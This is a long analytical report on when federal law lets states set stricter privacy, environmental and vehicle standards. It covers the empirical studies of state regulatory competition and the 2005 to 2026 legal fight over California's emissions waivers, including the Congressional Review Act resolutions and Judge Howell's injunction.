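The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 led to federal privacy rules for medical records. Those rules override a contrary state law unless the state law protects privacy more stringently. A state law is contrary if a hospital could not obey both it and the federal rules, or if it would obstruct the federal purpose. If federal rules give a hospital 30 days to hand over a patient's records and a state allows only 15, the hospital can meet both deadlines, so the state law stands whether or not it is more stringent.

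For state laws that are contrary, the Department of Health and Human Services wrote a definition in six parts. A state law is more stringent if it does one of the following:

- forbids or restricts a disclosure that federal rules would allow, other than to the patient or to federal officials checking compliance;
- gives patients greater rights to see or correct their own records;
- gives patients more information about how others use their records;
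- narrows the permission that patients give, or makes it harder to pressure them into giving it;
- requires more detailed or longer-lasting records of disclosures;
- protects the patient's privacy better in some other way.

A law can therefore qualify by keeping records from an employer or by giving patients access to them. By contrast, the FDA's definition of "more stringent" for medical devices includes any more restrictive rule, so the agency needed a separate public-health test to reject restrictions it thought did not benefit patients.

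The department proposed in 1999 to issue opinions on whether particular state laws were more stringent, but dropped the idea from its final rule. Hospitals and their lawyers decide that question first, and courts settle disputes. In *Opis Management Resources v. Secretary, Florida Agency for Health Care Administration* (2013), Florida law required nursing homes to release a dead resident's records to a spouse on request, but the homes had refused when the spouse was not the resident's legal representative. A federal appeals court held that federal law displaced Florida's, because the state law allowed disclosure for any reason without the resident's authorization.

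The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which covers the privacy of bank customers, displaces only state laws that are inconsistent with it. A state law is not inconsistent if a federal agency determines that it gives people greater protection. The Federal Trade Commission originally had this power, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has had it since 2011. The agency can act on its own initiative or on anyone's petition, but it must consult the regulator of the company concerned. The statute does not define "greater protection" or set a deadline for the agency's decision.

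North Dakota petitioned the commission about a state law that required banks to get customers' consent before sharing their information. The federal act only required banks to let customers object. The commission answered in 2001 that the two laws were not inconsistent because banks could comply with both, so it did not have to decide whether North Dakota's law gave greater protection.

If a stricter law did conflict with the federal one, the agency's silence would leave the stricter law in doubt, because the statute protects it only "as determined by" the agency. Courts can disagree and may take years, but any judge hearing a HIPAA case must rule and has six written criteria to apply.

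A state law found to be more protective under one federal statute can still be void under another. California passed a strict financial privacy law in 2003, but federal appeals courts held part of it void under the Fair Credit Reporting Act in rulings in 2005 and 2008. That act has its own clause on information sharing between affiliated companies, with no exception for more protective state laws.

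### The statutes side by side

"Void" and "stands" in the table describe a stricter state rule before any agency or court has ruled on it.

| Subject | Stricter state rule at first | Test | Agency's deadline | Decided case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Void | More stringent, or required by compelling local conditions; the FDA also considers public health | None | *Com. of Mass. v. Hayes* (1982): the FDA may refuse a stricter rule |
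| Appliance efficiency | Void | Unusual and compelling state interests, no significant national burden, no loss of product types | Six months, or up to a year | *California Energy Commission v. DOE* (2009): refusal set aside, but no waiver ordered |
| Hazardous cargo | Void if inconsistent with federal rules | At least as much protection, no unreasonable burden on commerce | None for waivers | New York City's ban on nuclear shipments (1985): waiver refused |
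| Truck and bus safety | Stands | Falls if it has no safety benefit, is incompatible or unreasonably burdens commerce | None | California's meal and rest breaks (2018): void for truck drivers |
| Chemicals during the pause | Void if new | Early state action; or peer-reviewed science, no undue burden and no federal violation | 110 days, then automatic approval | None known |
| Chemicals after the EPA's final decision | Void for the uses and hazards covered | Compelling conditions, best available science, no undue burden, no federal violation | 180 days, without automatic approval | None known |
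| Medical privacy (HIPAA) | Stands | Courts apply a six-part definition of "more stringent" | No agency decision needed | *Opis* (2013): Florida's disclosure law void |
| Financial privacy (Gramm-Leach-Bliley) | Stands unless inconsistent | An agency determines whether it gives greater protection | None | North Dakota's consent law (2001): not inconsistent |

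## Since 1992: What studies found when states exceeded federal standards

Congress set federal floors partly because it feared that states would weaken their standards to attract business. It restricted stricter state standards partly because manufacturers warned of a patchwork of differing state rules. Researchers have since tested how states and companies behave when a state exceeds the federal minimum.

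### Do states lower their standards to attract business?

Suppose two neighboring states would each prefer to limit a pollutant to 5 units, and a company is choosing between them for a new paper mill. One state offers a limit of 7, and the other responds with 9. If both keep loosening their limits, each ends up with dirtier air than it wanted and neither gains an advantage, which is called a race to the bottom. A federal limit of 6 would in theory end the race, because neither state could offer a looser one.

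Revesz attacked this reasoning in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992). A state that admits a factory in effect sells the right to locate there, accepting pollution in return for jobs and taxes. Competition among sellers of ordinary goods usually benefits society, so Revesz asked why competition among states should be different. A state with high unemployment might sensibly accept more pollution than a rich one. A federal floor might also just lead states to compete in other ways, such as by cutting taxes. Revesz treated pollution that drifts into other states as a separate problem.

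The comparison with a market works only if state officials give enough weight to their residents' health. Officials who care more about the publicity from opening a new plant than about illness twenty years later will allow too much pollution to attract industry. Swire, one of several legal scholars who responded to Revesz, thought that competition among states would fail without federal minimum standards.

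Matthew Potoski surveyed state clean air programs and reported in 2001 that a substantial number of states exceeded the EPA's standards in many kinds of programs. States tended to strengthen their programs when citizens demanded it, rather than weaken them under economic pressure. This is good evidence that competition does not push every state down to the federal minimum. It does not show what states would do without a minimum, because all of them had been subject to one for about thirty years.

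Adler argued in *When Is Two a Crowd?* that federal regulation can crowd out state regulation. Once a federal limit removes most of the harm, a state gains less from writing its own, and may accept the federal limit even if it would otherwise have chosen a stricter one. Potoski's survey cannot rule this out either.

States can also compete by relaxing enforcement without changing any written standard. Konisky tested whether states' enforcement of the federal air, water and hazardous-waste laws responded to enforcement in the states they competed with. Good Authority, a political science blog, reported that some states relaxed enforcement when their rivals did, but that states also increased it when their rivals did. Konisky speculated that states trying to attract service industries might advertise a clean environment much as they advertise good schools.

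More recently, Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of state enforcement of federal surface-mining and air pollution rules. They found that states responded more to laxer rivals than to stricter ones, as the race to the bottom predicts. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. The study does not settle the argument with Revesz, since less enforcement is not necessarily too little. But it suggests that a federal floor is better at stopping a race in written standards than a race in enforcement.

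### When companies follow the strictest market

David Vogel described the opposite possibility in *Trading Up* (1995) and named it the California effect. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a volume of essays that grew out of Vogel's book, calls it a "race to the top". A company that wants to sell in a large market with strict rules must build a product that meets them. It may then sell the same product everywhere, and it may also support strict rules elsewhere, because they would burden competitors that have not yet invested in meeting them.

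Suppose a manufacturer sells 10 million heaters a year. A version that meets the stricter state standard costs $30 more to make, and a second production line, which would let the manufacturer make both versions, costs $200 million a year. If strict states buy 1 million heaters, the manufacturer will run two lines, because giving the other 9 million buyers the strict version would cost $270 million. If strict states buy 4 million, giving everyone else the strict version would cost $180 million, so the manufacturer will make only that version.

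A state's stricter standard leads companies to change what they sell in other states only if the state's market is large, separate versions are expensive to make, and the rule concerns the product itself. A limit on smoke from California's factories gives a company no reason to clean up its plants in Ohio. The effect should be strongest for products that companies prefer to sell in one form nationwide, as AI developers do with their models.

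Carmakers met these conditions only in part. They could afford to build both "federal cars" and "California cars", and California's standards spread largely because other governments copied them. Perkins and Neumayer (2012) looked for similar copying abroad. Their paper, *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, found that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to countries with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. That fits Vogel's theory, although a country already planning to tighten its standards might also seek out those markets.

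California seems to have had much less influence over pollution from other sources. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, used data on the cost of each state's pollution controls from 1977 to 1994 to test whether other states followed California, and found "at best a minor role" for it. Cost is an imperfect measure of strictness, because the same rules will cost more in a state with many oil refineries than in one with mostly offices.

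### What stricter gasoline did for the air

Gasoline rules are an unusually good test of stricter state standards because a new blend goes into every car on the road almost at once, whereas a new-car standard takes years to have its full effect. Gasoline gives off volatile organic compounds (VOCs), which react with nitrogen oxides to form ozone, a main ingredient of smog. Federal rules limited the total amount of VOCs and let refiners choose which ones to remove. California's rules, which took effect in 1996, set a stricter limit on the total and also limited the compounds most likely to form ozone.

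Auffhammer and Kellogg (2011), in *Clearing the Air?*, compared ozone at the same monitors before and after each gasoline rule began, then compared those changes with changes in places where no new rule had started. They concluded that the federal rules had not improved air quality. They estimated that the federal program's cleaner "reformulated" gasoline reduced ozone by only 2 to 3%, while California's gasoline reduced it by 6 to 9% in comparable models. In the area around Los Angeles and San Diego, the reduction was 16%.

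The difference came from what refiners chose to remove. Some VOCs are almost 80 times as reactive as others, and butane, the cheapest to remove, is not among the most reactive. Suppose a gallon of gasoline gives off 10 grams of butane and 2 grams of a compound that forms 20 times as much ozone per gram. If we score ozone formation by counting each gram of butane as 1 point, the gallon scores 50. A refiner required to cut total VOCs by 3 grams removes butane, and the score falls to 47. If the rule instead requires halving the more reactive compound, the refiner removes only 1 gram, but the score falls to 30.

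California's rule cost 8 to 11 cents a gallon, against 1 to 1.5 cents for the federal one. In *Improving Air Quality by Reformulating Gasoline*, a *Resources* magazine article, Auffhammer and Kellogg roughly estimated that the lives saved were worth more than the cost. The ozone benefit seemed limited in other parts of California. Just lowering the federal limit would not have produced all of California's gains, because refiners would probably have removed more butane first. A law that let states set stricter limits only on what the federal rule already measures would have ruled out California's approach.

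One weakness of the study is that the new gasoline reached all of California in March 1996 and stayed in use all year, so anything else that reduced the state's ozone from that date could look like an effect of the fuel.

Aldy and Auffhammer (2023), in *Localizing Environmental Regulation*, rebuilt the data and extended them to 2020. They confirmed the main result for the years before 2004, finding that California's gasoline reduced ozone by 8 to 15%. After 2003, six of their seven models still showed large reductions, but their preferred model showed no significant effect. The effect of federal reformulated gasoline also disappeared.

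Cleaner cars probably explain much of the change. A car from 2000 that just met the federal limit emitted 600 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per mile, so a fuel that cut emissions by 22% eliminated 132 milligrams per mile. By 2010 the average limit was 70 milligrams, and the same percentage cut eliminated only about 15. A stricter state standard can therefore become less useful as other federal standards tighten.

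Special blends that other states adopted had little or no measurable effect on ozone in either period. Aldy and Auffhammer found lower VOC and nitrogen oxide emissions in those states, but those figures came from the EPA's computer models rather than instruments.

### What differing fuel rules did to prices

A 2008 study by Brown and co-authors measured the cost of a patchwork of fuel rules by comparing wholesale gasoline prices in regulated cities with prices in a control group. Regulation raised the price by an average of 3 cents a gallon, but the effect differed by as much as 8 cents between cities, partly because the rules isolated some cities from their neighbors more than others. A city with a unique blend can't bring in fuel from neighboring cities when its own supplier raises the price.

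Chakravorty, Nauges and Thomas (2008), in *Clean Air Regulation and Heterogeneity in US Gasoline Prices*, counted more than 45 gasoline blends nationwide. They used differences in fuel rules between places as a sign of refiners' power over prices, and found that regulation raised wholesale prices.

Aldy and Auffhammer estimated that from 2000 to 2012, federal reformulated gasoline added 6 to 9 cents a gallon to prices, while prices in California were 24 to 26 cents higher than in comparison cities. Their price data began after California had introduced its gasoline, so the gap also includes the effects of the state's other rules and any lack of competition among its refiners. They found no significant price effect from other states' special blends. A patchwork of state rules can raise prices, but the increase depends on how many rules there are and whether neighboring markets can still trade,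 so it can differ considerably from the average.

### How a federal average can undo a state standard

A stricter state standard can also make companies sell dirtier products in other states. Federal fuel-economy rules apply to the average for each manufacturer's nationwide sales, calculated separately for passenger cars and light trucks, so individual vehicles can be well above or below it.

Suppose a carmaker sells 100 cars, 40 in strict states and 60 elsewhere. The federal rule allows an average of 4 gallons per 100 miles, and at first its cars average exactly that in every state. The strict states then require an average of 3.4 gallons. If every car drives 100 miles, the 40 cars there now use 136 gallons instead of 160. The federal rule still allows 400 gallons for all 100 cars, which leaves 264 for the other 60. The carmaker can therefore sell less efficient cars in the other states,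 averaging 4.4 gallons, and total fuel use stays at 400 gallons.

Economists call this leakage, and in the example it is 100%. It would not happen if the federal rule limited every car to 4 gallons, because cars in the other states could not use any more fuel. The strict states would then keep the whole saving of 24 gallons.

Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2009), in *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations*, estimated the leakage that California's greenhouse-gas limits for cars, which 14 states had pledged to adopt, would cause. In their model, seven groups of manufacturers chose prices and fuel economy to maximize profit while meeting state and federal rules. Buyers chose among new and used vehicles, and owners decided how long to keep old ones. The model used data on the 2006 fleet, General Motors' estimates of how buyers respond to prices, and engineering estimates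 of what better fuel economy costs.

In the first year, new cars in the strict states burned about 127 million fewer gallons of gasoline. New cars elsewhere burned about 91 million more, and used cars 11 million more, partly because higher prices for new cars led people to keep old ones. These increases offset about 80% of the saving. They did not offset all of it because several manufacturers already beat the federal average, so the state rule did not free them to sell more large cars elsewhere, and the others had to cut prices to do so.

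In the model, inventions prompted by state standards brought only a small benefit, though supporters of state action often expect them to benefit everyone. A better engine made it easier to meet the federal average, so manufacturers could sell more large cars and still comply. Leakage dropped sharply only if more than 90% of the fuel-economy gains came from inventions that manufacturers could use everywhere, and the paper's best estimate was 40%.

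Goulder and colleagues also varied the share of the national car market that the strict states covered. The table shows the results in billions of gallons from 2009 to 2020.

| Share of market | Saved in strict states | Added elsewhere | Net saving | Cost per gallon saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (California alone) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | $9.67 |
| 41.5% (main estimate) | 9.6 | 5.5 | 4.0 | $7.77 |
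| 70% | 17.4 | 5.8 | 11.7 | $4.86 |
| 100% | 27.4 | None | 27.4 | $2.99 |

Saving the same 4 billion gallons by tightening the federal standard would have cost $4.52 a gallon, so the state standards were 72% more expensive. The policy is least cost-effective for a state acting alone, and each state that joins makes it more effective for the others.

The federal government and the states agreed in 2009 to tighten the national standard instead. *Unintended Consequences From Nested State and Federal Regulations* (2012), the published version of the study, estimated that the agreement avoided 74% leakage in the first phase of the state limits and that 65% leakage was still possible in the second.

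These figures are all model forecasts, and nobody observed carmakers shifting their sales this way. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the basic mechanism is arithmetic. The same problem arises under a federal cap on total emissions, where a company that pollutes less in one state can sell its spare permits in another. Goulder and Stavins (2012), in *Interactions between State and Federal Climate Change Policies*, found that the problem does not arise where federal policy sets a price on emissions, such as a tax, because a company pays the same tax in Texas whatever California does.

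Emissions from electricity can leak to other states even without a federal average. California's power companies now buy cleaner power from other states, but Legal Planet's *What Hath California Wrought?* (2019) pointed out that generators may be selling their clean power to California and their dirty power to other buyers. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem concluded more generally in *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) that extra local policies can reduce or increase emissions elsewhere, depending on their design.

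### When the federal standard responds

The leakage estimate assumes that a state rule does not change the federal standard. Goulder and colleagues recognized that state action might speed up federal policy but did not model this. Linn (2023), in *Emissions Standards and Electric Vehicle Targets for Passenger Vehicles*, examined what happens if a state rule does change the federal standard.

California required manufacturers to sell a minimum share of plug-in vehicles, and it set its targets years before federal agencies finished their standards for the same model years. When the agencies estimated the cost of tighter federal standards, they assumed manufacturers would meet the state targets. This made the estimates lower, since manufacturers already had to build the plug-ins.

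In *Can State-Level Regulations Help Reduce National Emissions from Passenger Vehicles?*, Linn estimated buyers' preferences from about 1.5 million survey responses collected between 2010 and 2018, and simulated the market under different rules. With the federal standards held fixed, California's program appeared to cost at least $15,000 for each additional plug-in vehicle without reducing national emissions. But a stricter state target increased the benefit to society of tightening the federal standards, from $9 billion under California's weaker target to $22 billion under its stricter one. If the stricter target led federal agencies to tighten their standards by 15%, the state program would reduce carbon dioxide emissions at a cost of $50 to $100 a ton.

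Linn showed that tighter federal standards became more worthwhile, but not that the agencies chose them for that reason. An administration that wants looser standards could ignore the extra benefit, in which case the leakage estimate would be more accurate.

### Floors, ceilings and one special state

Buzbee argued for federal floors in 2007 on the grounds that states can correct a federal standard that is too lax, while under a ceiling everyone has to wait for federal regulators to change it. Under a ceiling, an industry that prefers a lax limit also has only one agency to hold off. But a floor doesn't let states correct a federal standard that is too strict. If the right limit for a pollutant is 5 units and federal regulators choose 2, no state can allow 5.

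The gasoline studies support Buzbee's view. Federal regulators let refiners remove the wrong chemicals, and California could correct the mistake without waiting for them. The leakage studies add a condition that Buzbee's comparison leaves out. A state's correction does much less good if the federal floor is an average, because companies can sell dirtier products elsewhere and still meet it.

Ann Carlson's *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change* (2009) defended giving one state a special role, as Congress did with California's car standards. The chosen state experiments, the federal government borrows what works, and the state then moves ahead again. Manufacturers face at most two standards. The state also has good reason to build a large expert staff, because it knows Congress will let it regulate for decades.

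Linn's findings fit this account, and so does the contrast between California's gasoline and other states' special blends. But California also had some of the country's worst smog, so it had more to gain from a good rule than other states. Carlson's argument rests on a few cases, and nobody can test how another state would have done in California's place. Having one leading state also has a drawback for the states that follow it. If they copy California's car standards, they get rules that Californians wrote for California's air, and they aren't allowed to adjust them.

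## 2005–2026: The dispute over California's greenhouse-gas waivers

California's place as the leading state depends on its waivers. The EPA had never refused one outright until 2008, when it rejected California's request to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. Five administrations have now dealt with these limits, and each one after the first has reversed its predecessor's decision or tried to.

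### 2005–2009: What California "needs"

In 2002 the California legislature ordered limits on greenhouse gases from new cars, starting with 2009 models. The state asked for a waiver in December 2005. The EPA put off a decision while the Supreme Court considered whether greenhouse gases were pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The Court ruled in April 2007 that they were, and in November California sued the EPA for taking too long. Administrator Stephen Johnson announced the next month that he would deny the waiver, and he published his reasons in March 2008.

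Johnson refused the waiver because he found that California did not need "such State standards" to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions. The EPA had usually read the ambiguous phrase "such State standards" to mean California's vehicle program as a whole, and smog in Los Angeles was always bad enough to show that the state needed one. For greenhouse gases, Johnson read it to mean the particular standards in the request.

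California's mountains and weather trap smog near the cars that cause it, but greenhouse gases spread through the whole atmosphere, so a ton emitted in Ohio warms California as much as a ton emitted in Los Angeles. Johnson concluded that California's cars and geography did not cause the warming. He also found that its effects on California would not differ enough from those on the rest of the country to count as extraordinary.

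Johnson's reading fits poorly with the 1977 amendment, which lets California accept a looser limit on carbon monoxide to get a tighter one on nitrogen oxides. Nobody could show that the state needs the looser limit for its own sake, so testing each standard separately would undo the trade that Congress allowed. But under the older reading, no standard can fail the test as long as Los Angeles has bad smog, even if the standard has little to do with conditions in California.

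A House committee reported in 2008 that the EPA's career staff had supported the waiver, and that Johnson had favored granting at least part of it before he spoke with the White House.

Within a week of taking office, President Obama asked the EPA to reconsider, and it granted the waiver in July 2009. The agency went back to judging the program as a whole, but it also considered the narrower question, on which the burden of proof from *MEMA* again helped California. *Memorandum Opinion*, a 2026 ruling by Judge Beryl Howell, quotes the agency's answer: opponents had to show why the effects of warming on California's ozone, mountain snow, farm water and wildfires were not compelling and extraordinary, and they had failed to do so.

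California could not enforce its limits during the three and a half years it waited for the waiver. By the time the waiver was granted, federal regulators were preparing national limits, and the state had agreed to accept cars that met them, starting with the 2012 models. The waiver then mattered mainly as a fallback in case the federal government weakened its limits.

### 2013–2022: Withdrawal and reinstatement

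In January 2013 the EPA granted a waiver for California's next program, Advanced Clean Cars. The program covered both smog-forming pollution and greenhouse gases and required carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles. California wanted new cars and light trucks in 2025 to emit 34% less carbon dioxide than those in 2016.

California needed its fallback in 2018, when the Trump administration proposed to freeze the federal limits and withdraw the parts of the 2013 waiver that covered greenhouse gases and zero-emission vehicles. It withdrew them in September 2019. The EPA again found that California did not need these particular standards, because climate change was not a local enough problem.

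The agency's other reason came from outside section 209. A 1975 federal law bars states from adopting rules "related to" fuel economy standards. A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend almost entirely on how much fuel it burns, so limiting those emissions is nearly the same as limiting fuel use. The Department of Transportation declared California's limits void under that law, and the EPA said it could not keep a waiver for void rules. Federal district courts in Vermont and California had rejected the fuel-economy argument in 2007. The EPA had also declined for decades to consider objections from outside section 209 when deciding on waivers.

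Section 209(b) does not mention withdrawing a waiver. The administration argued that the power to grant a waiver implied the power to reconsider it, while California replied that it and other states had relied on this one for six years. No court settled the question, because the Biden administration reopened the matter in 2021 and reinstated the waiver in March 2022. In reinstating it, the EPA cited doubts about its authority to withdraw a waiver so long after granting it.

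The withdrawal affected carmakers less than it might have. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep cutting emissions, because they had already invested in cleaner models and saw growing demand for electric cars. Carmakers also plan models years in advance, so they have some reason to prepare for a stricter rule that the next president may restore.

### *Ohio v. EPA* and *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA*

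Ohio and 16 other states challenged the 2022 reinstatement. They argued that the Constitution requires Congress to treat states as equal sovereigns, so Congress could not let California keep a power over car emissions that it had taken from the other 49. If accepted, this argument would have ended every waiver California held. The states relied on *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), in which the Supreme Court struck down the formula used to decide which states needed federal approval to change their voting rules.

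The D.C. Circuit rejected the states' equal-sovereignty argument in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The Supreme Court had applied that principle mainly to the terms on which new states joined the Union and to federal control over elections. The D.C. Circuit declined to extend it to interstate commerce, which Congress often regulates in ways that affect states differently. In December 2024 the Supreme Court refused to hear the states' appeal, although Justice Thomas would have taken it. Congress can therefore still give California a special role, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

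In the same case, fuel producers made the narrower claim that Congress created the waiver for local air pollution, so the EPA could not use it for greenhouse gases. The D.C. Circuit dismissed this claim because the producers lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to show an injury that a court ruling could remedy. Carmakers needed years to change their plans, and the court saw no evidence that they would sell more gasoline cars in the relevant model years if it struck down the waiver.

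The Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision by 7 to 2 in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025). California had designed its rules to reduce gasoline use, so ending them would probably restore at least some of the producers' lost sales. The ruling lets fuel companies challenge waivers for rules that directly regulate only carmakers.

The Court did not decide whether the EPA may grant a waiver for greenhouse gases. In September 2025 the D.C. Circuit asked the parties to propose next steps, according to Inside EPA's *Court Eyes Next Steps In Fight Over EPA's 2022 California Emissions Waiver* (2025). It has since put the case on hold several times at their request. In March 2026 the EPA told the court that it might take action that would make a ruling unnecessary. The EPA has taken both positions on the question in the twenty years since California's request, and the courts have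 not resolved it.

### 2025: Congress cancels three waivers

The 2019 withdrawal took 13 months from proposal to final decision, and the next administration reversed it within three years. The Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996 offered the second Trump administration a faster method with a longer effect. The CRA requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress generally has 60 days to act. After 20 days, 30 senators can force a resolution of disapproval out of committee. Senate debate is limited to 10 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster, and a simple majority is enough. Once the president signs the resolution, the rule is void, and the agency may not issue a substantially similar one unless Congress passes a new law.

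The Congressional Review Act (CRA) covers only rules. On February 14, 2025, EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin announced that the agency would send Congress three Biden-era waivers, and he called them rules. One covered Advanced Clean Cars II, which required electric vehicles to make up 35% of new cars sold in California in 2026 and 100% in 2035. Another covered a similar but less demanding program for trucks, and the third covered limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy-duty engines. Nobody had used the CRA against California's waivers before, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025).

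The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress on what the CRA covers, concluded in March that the waivers were not rules. In federal administrative law, a rule sets general policy for the future, and an order decides a particular case. The EPA grants a waiver to one applicant after examining the facts of one program, so GAO classified the waivers as orders. GAO added that even if a waiver were a rule, the CRA would not cover it, because it would apply only to California and the CRA excludes rules "of particular applicability". The EPA had stated in its waiver decisions that the CRA did not apply. GAO asked the agency why it had changed its position, but the agency did not explain.

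The Senate parliamentarian, who advises senators on procedure, agreed with GAO. The House passed the three resolutions anyway on April 30 and May 1. Several senators did not want to overrule the parliamentarian, so the Republican leadership proposed a point of order that let the Senate use the fast procedure for resolutions meeting the CRA's requirements. The Senate adopted it and narrowly passed all three resolutions, and President Trump signed them on June 12. States that had copied these three programs lost their authority too.

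### Can a court undo the resolutions?

California and ten other states sued the same day in federal court in northern California. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, the states argue that the EPA had no authority to turn its waivers into rules and did so as a pretext, and that Congress had never before used the CRA outside its intended scope. They also claim violations of the separation of powers and the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states.

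The EPA replied, "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law," according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025). In a brief described in its *California v. United States*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued that courts cannot hear a claim that Congress violated the Congressional Review Act (CRA) while passing a law. It also defended Congress's view that the waivers were rules.

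The defense has a strong argument, because both chambers passed the resolutions and the president signed them, as the Constitution requires for any statute. Congress could also have canceled the waivers with an ordinary bill, as Mondaq's *District Court Enjoins EPA From Reclassifying California’s Clean Air Act Waivers* points out. The CRA's only advantage was that supporters didn't need 60 votes to end a filibuster. To restore the waivers, a court might have to strike down a law because the Senate used the wrong procedure to pass it, but the Constitution lets each chamber set its own procedures.

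The CRA also bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the California court, applied that bar in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2019). It refused to hear statutory claims against a resolution canceling a federal wildlife regulation, even though the Interior Department had sent the regulation to Congress a month after it took effect. At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam thought this precedent posed "a significant challenge" to some of the states' claims (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*). He also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted (Vadum, 2026, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*). The case was still pending in November.

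Even a partial victory could help California. The ban on issuing a substantially similar rule applies only if the waivers were rules. If a court left the waivers canceled but held that they were orders, a later administration could argue that it was free to grant similar ones.

### 2026: Six more waivers

On June 12, 2026, a year after the president signed the resolutions, the EPA sent Congress four more waivers. The oldest was the 2009 greenhouse-gas waiver, which had been in effect for almost 17 years. The CRA requires an agency to report a rule's proposed effective date, and the EPA wrote "N/A" for these four. In July, the EPA sent two more, both for rules on ships and boats. The table shows the status of all nine in early December 2026.

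| Waiver | EPA decision published | Sent to Congress | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Clean Trucks | 2023 | February 2025 | Canceled June 2025; states suing |
| Advanced Clean Cars II | 2025 | February 2025 | Canceled June 2025; states suing |
| Nitrogen oxides from heavy-duty engines | 2025 | February 2025 | Canceled June 2025; states suing |
| First greenhouse-gas standards for cars | 2009 | June 2026 | In force; no Senate vote |
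| Advanced Clean Cars | 2013 | June 2026 | In force; no Senate vote |
| Reinstatement of Advanced Clean Cars | 2022 | June 2026 | In force; no Senate vote |
| Small engines, such as those in lawn mowers | 2025 | June 2026 | In force; no Senate vote |
| Ships in port | 2023 | July 2026 | Both chambers voted to cancel; awaiting the president |
| Harbor craft | 2025 | July 2026 | House voted to cancel; Senate vote expected |

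The EPA argued that the waivers had "prospective, national effects" because other states could copy California's standards, and that earlier administrations had broken the law by not sending the waivers to Congress. *EPA incites another Hill fight over California waivers* (Guillén, 2026) reports that Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming accused California of trying to impose "a nationwide EV mandate" indirectly. In a statement on the July waivers, the EPA blamed the ship rule for higher shipping costs across the country. California Attorney General Rob Bonta argued that federal standards should be a minimum that states could exceed.

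Holt Edwards (2026), a lawyer at Bracewell, thought the EPA was probably in a stronger legal position going through Congress than withdrawing the waivers itself, because Congress would decide whether to act.

### Order or rule: Judge Howell's injunction

California sued on June 22, this time before Congress had voted. Guillén (2026) reported in *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump’s air waiver rollback* that, at a hearing in August, Judge Howell worried that agencies could "willy-nilly decide" what was a rule and what was an order, but also doubted whether she could hear the case. On September 2, Howell granted California a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues.

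The EPA claimed that it had only sent Congress a report and had not reclassified anything. But it had announced in a press release that it had "determined that each of these waivers is a rule", after saying in all four original decisions that the waivers were not rules. Howell reasoned that either the Administrator had misled Congress or the agency had reclassified the waivers, and she assumed the latter.

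Howell then addressed the CRA's bar on judicial review. The CRA takes its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, and narrows it, so an action that is not a rule under that law cannot be one under the CRA. She held that courts may review how an agency classifies its action, but not its report to Congress. Otherwise, an agency could protect any decision from the courts by calling it a rule and sending it to Congress.

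The EPA cited *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), in which the Supreme Court broadly interpreted a bar on judicial review of certain immigration decisions. Howell replied that the immigration statute barred review of any determination "with respect to" its subject, and that the CRA has no such phrase. This distinction is probably the most vulnerable part of her ruling. The EPA reclassified the waivers to send them to Congress, so an appeals court may decide that California was really challenging the report.

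California also had to prove standing. It could not rely on the risk that Congress would cancel the waivers, because no court can forbid Congress to vote, but Howell accepted two other injuries. First, if the waivers were rules rather than licenses, California would lose the right that federal license holders usually have to written notice and a chance to correct any problem before an agency starts to withdraw the license. Second, the state was already spending money on replacement regulations, because without the waivers it could miss national air quality standards and lose federal highway funds.

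Howell gave two main reasons for considering the waivers orders:

- Agencies make rules through rulemaking and orders through adjudication, and the EPA had adjudicated. In its 2009 decision it explained that it was applying existing law to a specific request, and that it directly determined only California's rights. An agency cannot turn an order into a rule years later by renaming it.
- Each waiver depended on the facts of one state's program. Other states' freedom to copy California did not change that, because a class action can also affect many people without becoming legislation. Only a minority of states had copied the standards anyway.

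The EPA barely contested these points, since it denied having reclassified anything. It cited no statute that allowed a reclassification and gave no reasons for one. Howell therefore ruled on the central question after hearing little argument for the other side. The 2019 withdrawal might have helped the EPA, because the agency carried it out by rulemaking. If the EPA can withdraw a waiver through a rule, the distinction between waivers and rules is less clear than her opinion suggests.

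In 2009, fuel industry trade associations relied on the EPA's view that a waiver was not a rule, but by 2021 one of them was arguing that a waiver was a "major rule" under the Congressional Review Act.

### After the injunction

The injunction, Howell's *Order* (2026), required the EPA to correct its public statements and stop giving effect to the reclassification of the four waivers "and other such reclassifications". It did not bind Congress or remove the resolutions members had already introduced. On September 9, California asked for explicit protection of the two July waivers (Mealey's, *Calif. Seeks Injunction For 2 Later-Filed EPA Reclassifications In CAA Waiver Suit*, 2026), and Howell extended the injunction to them within a week.

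The House voted to cancel both July waivers anyway, by 216 to 211 and 214 to 208, according to Random Lengths News' *Congress Aims To Repeal Harbor Clean Air Rules* (2026). On December 3 the Senate voted 52 to 46 to cancel the one for ships in port, according to LAist's *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships* (2026). The Senate had been expected to vote in September on some of the four June waivers but did not, and it has effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure on them, according to Shepardson's *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (2026).

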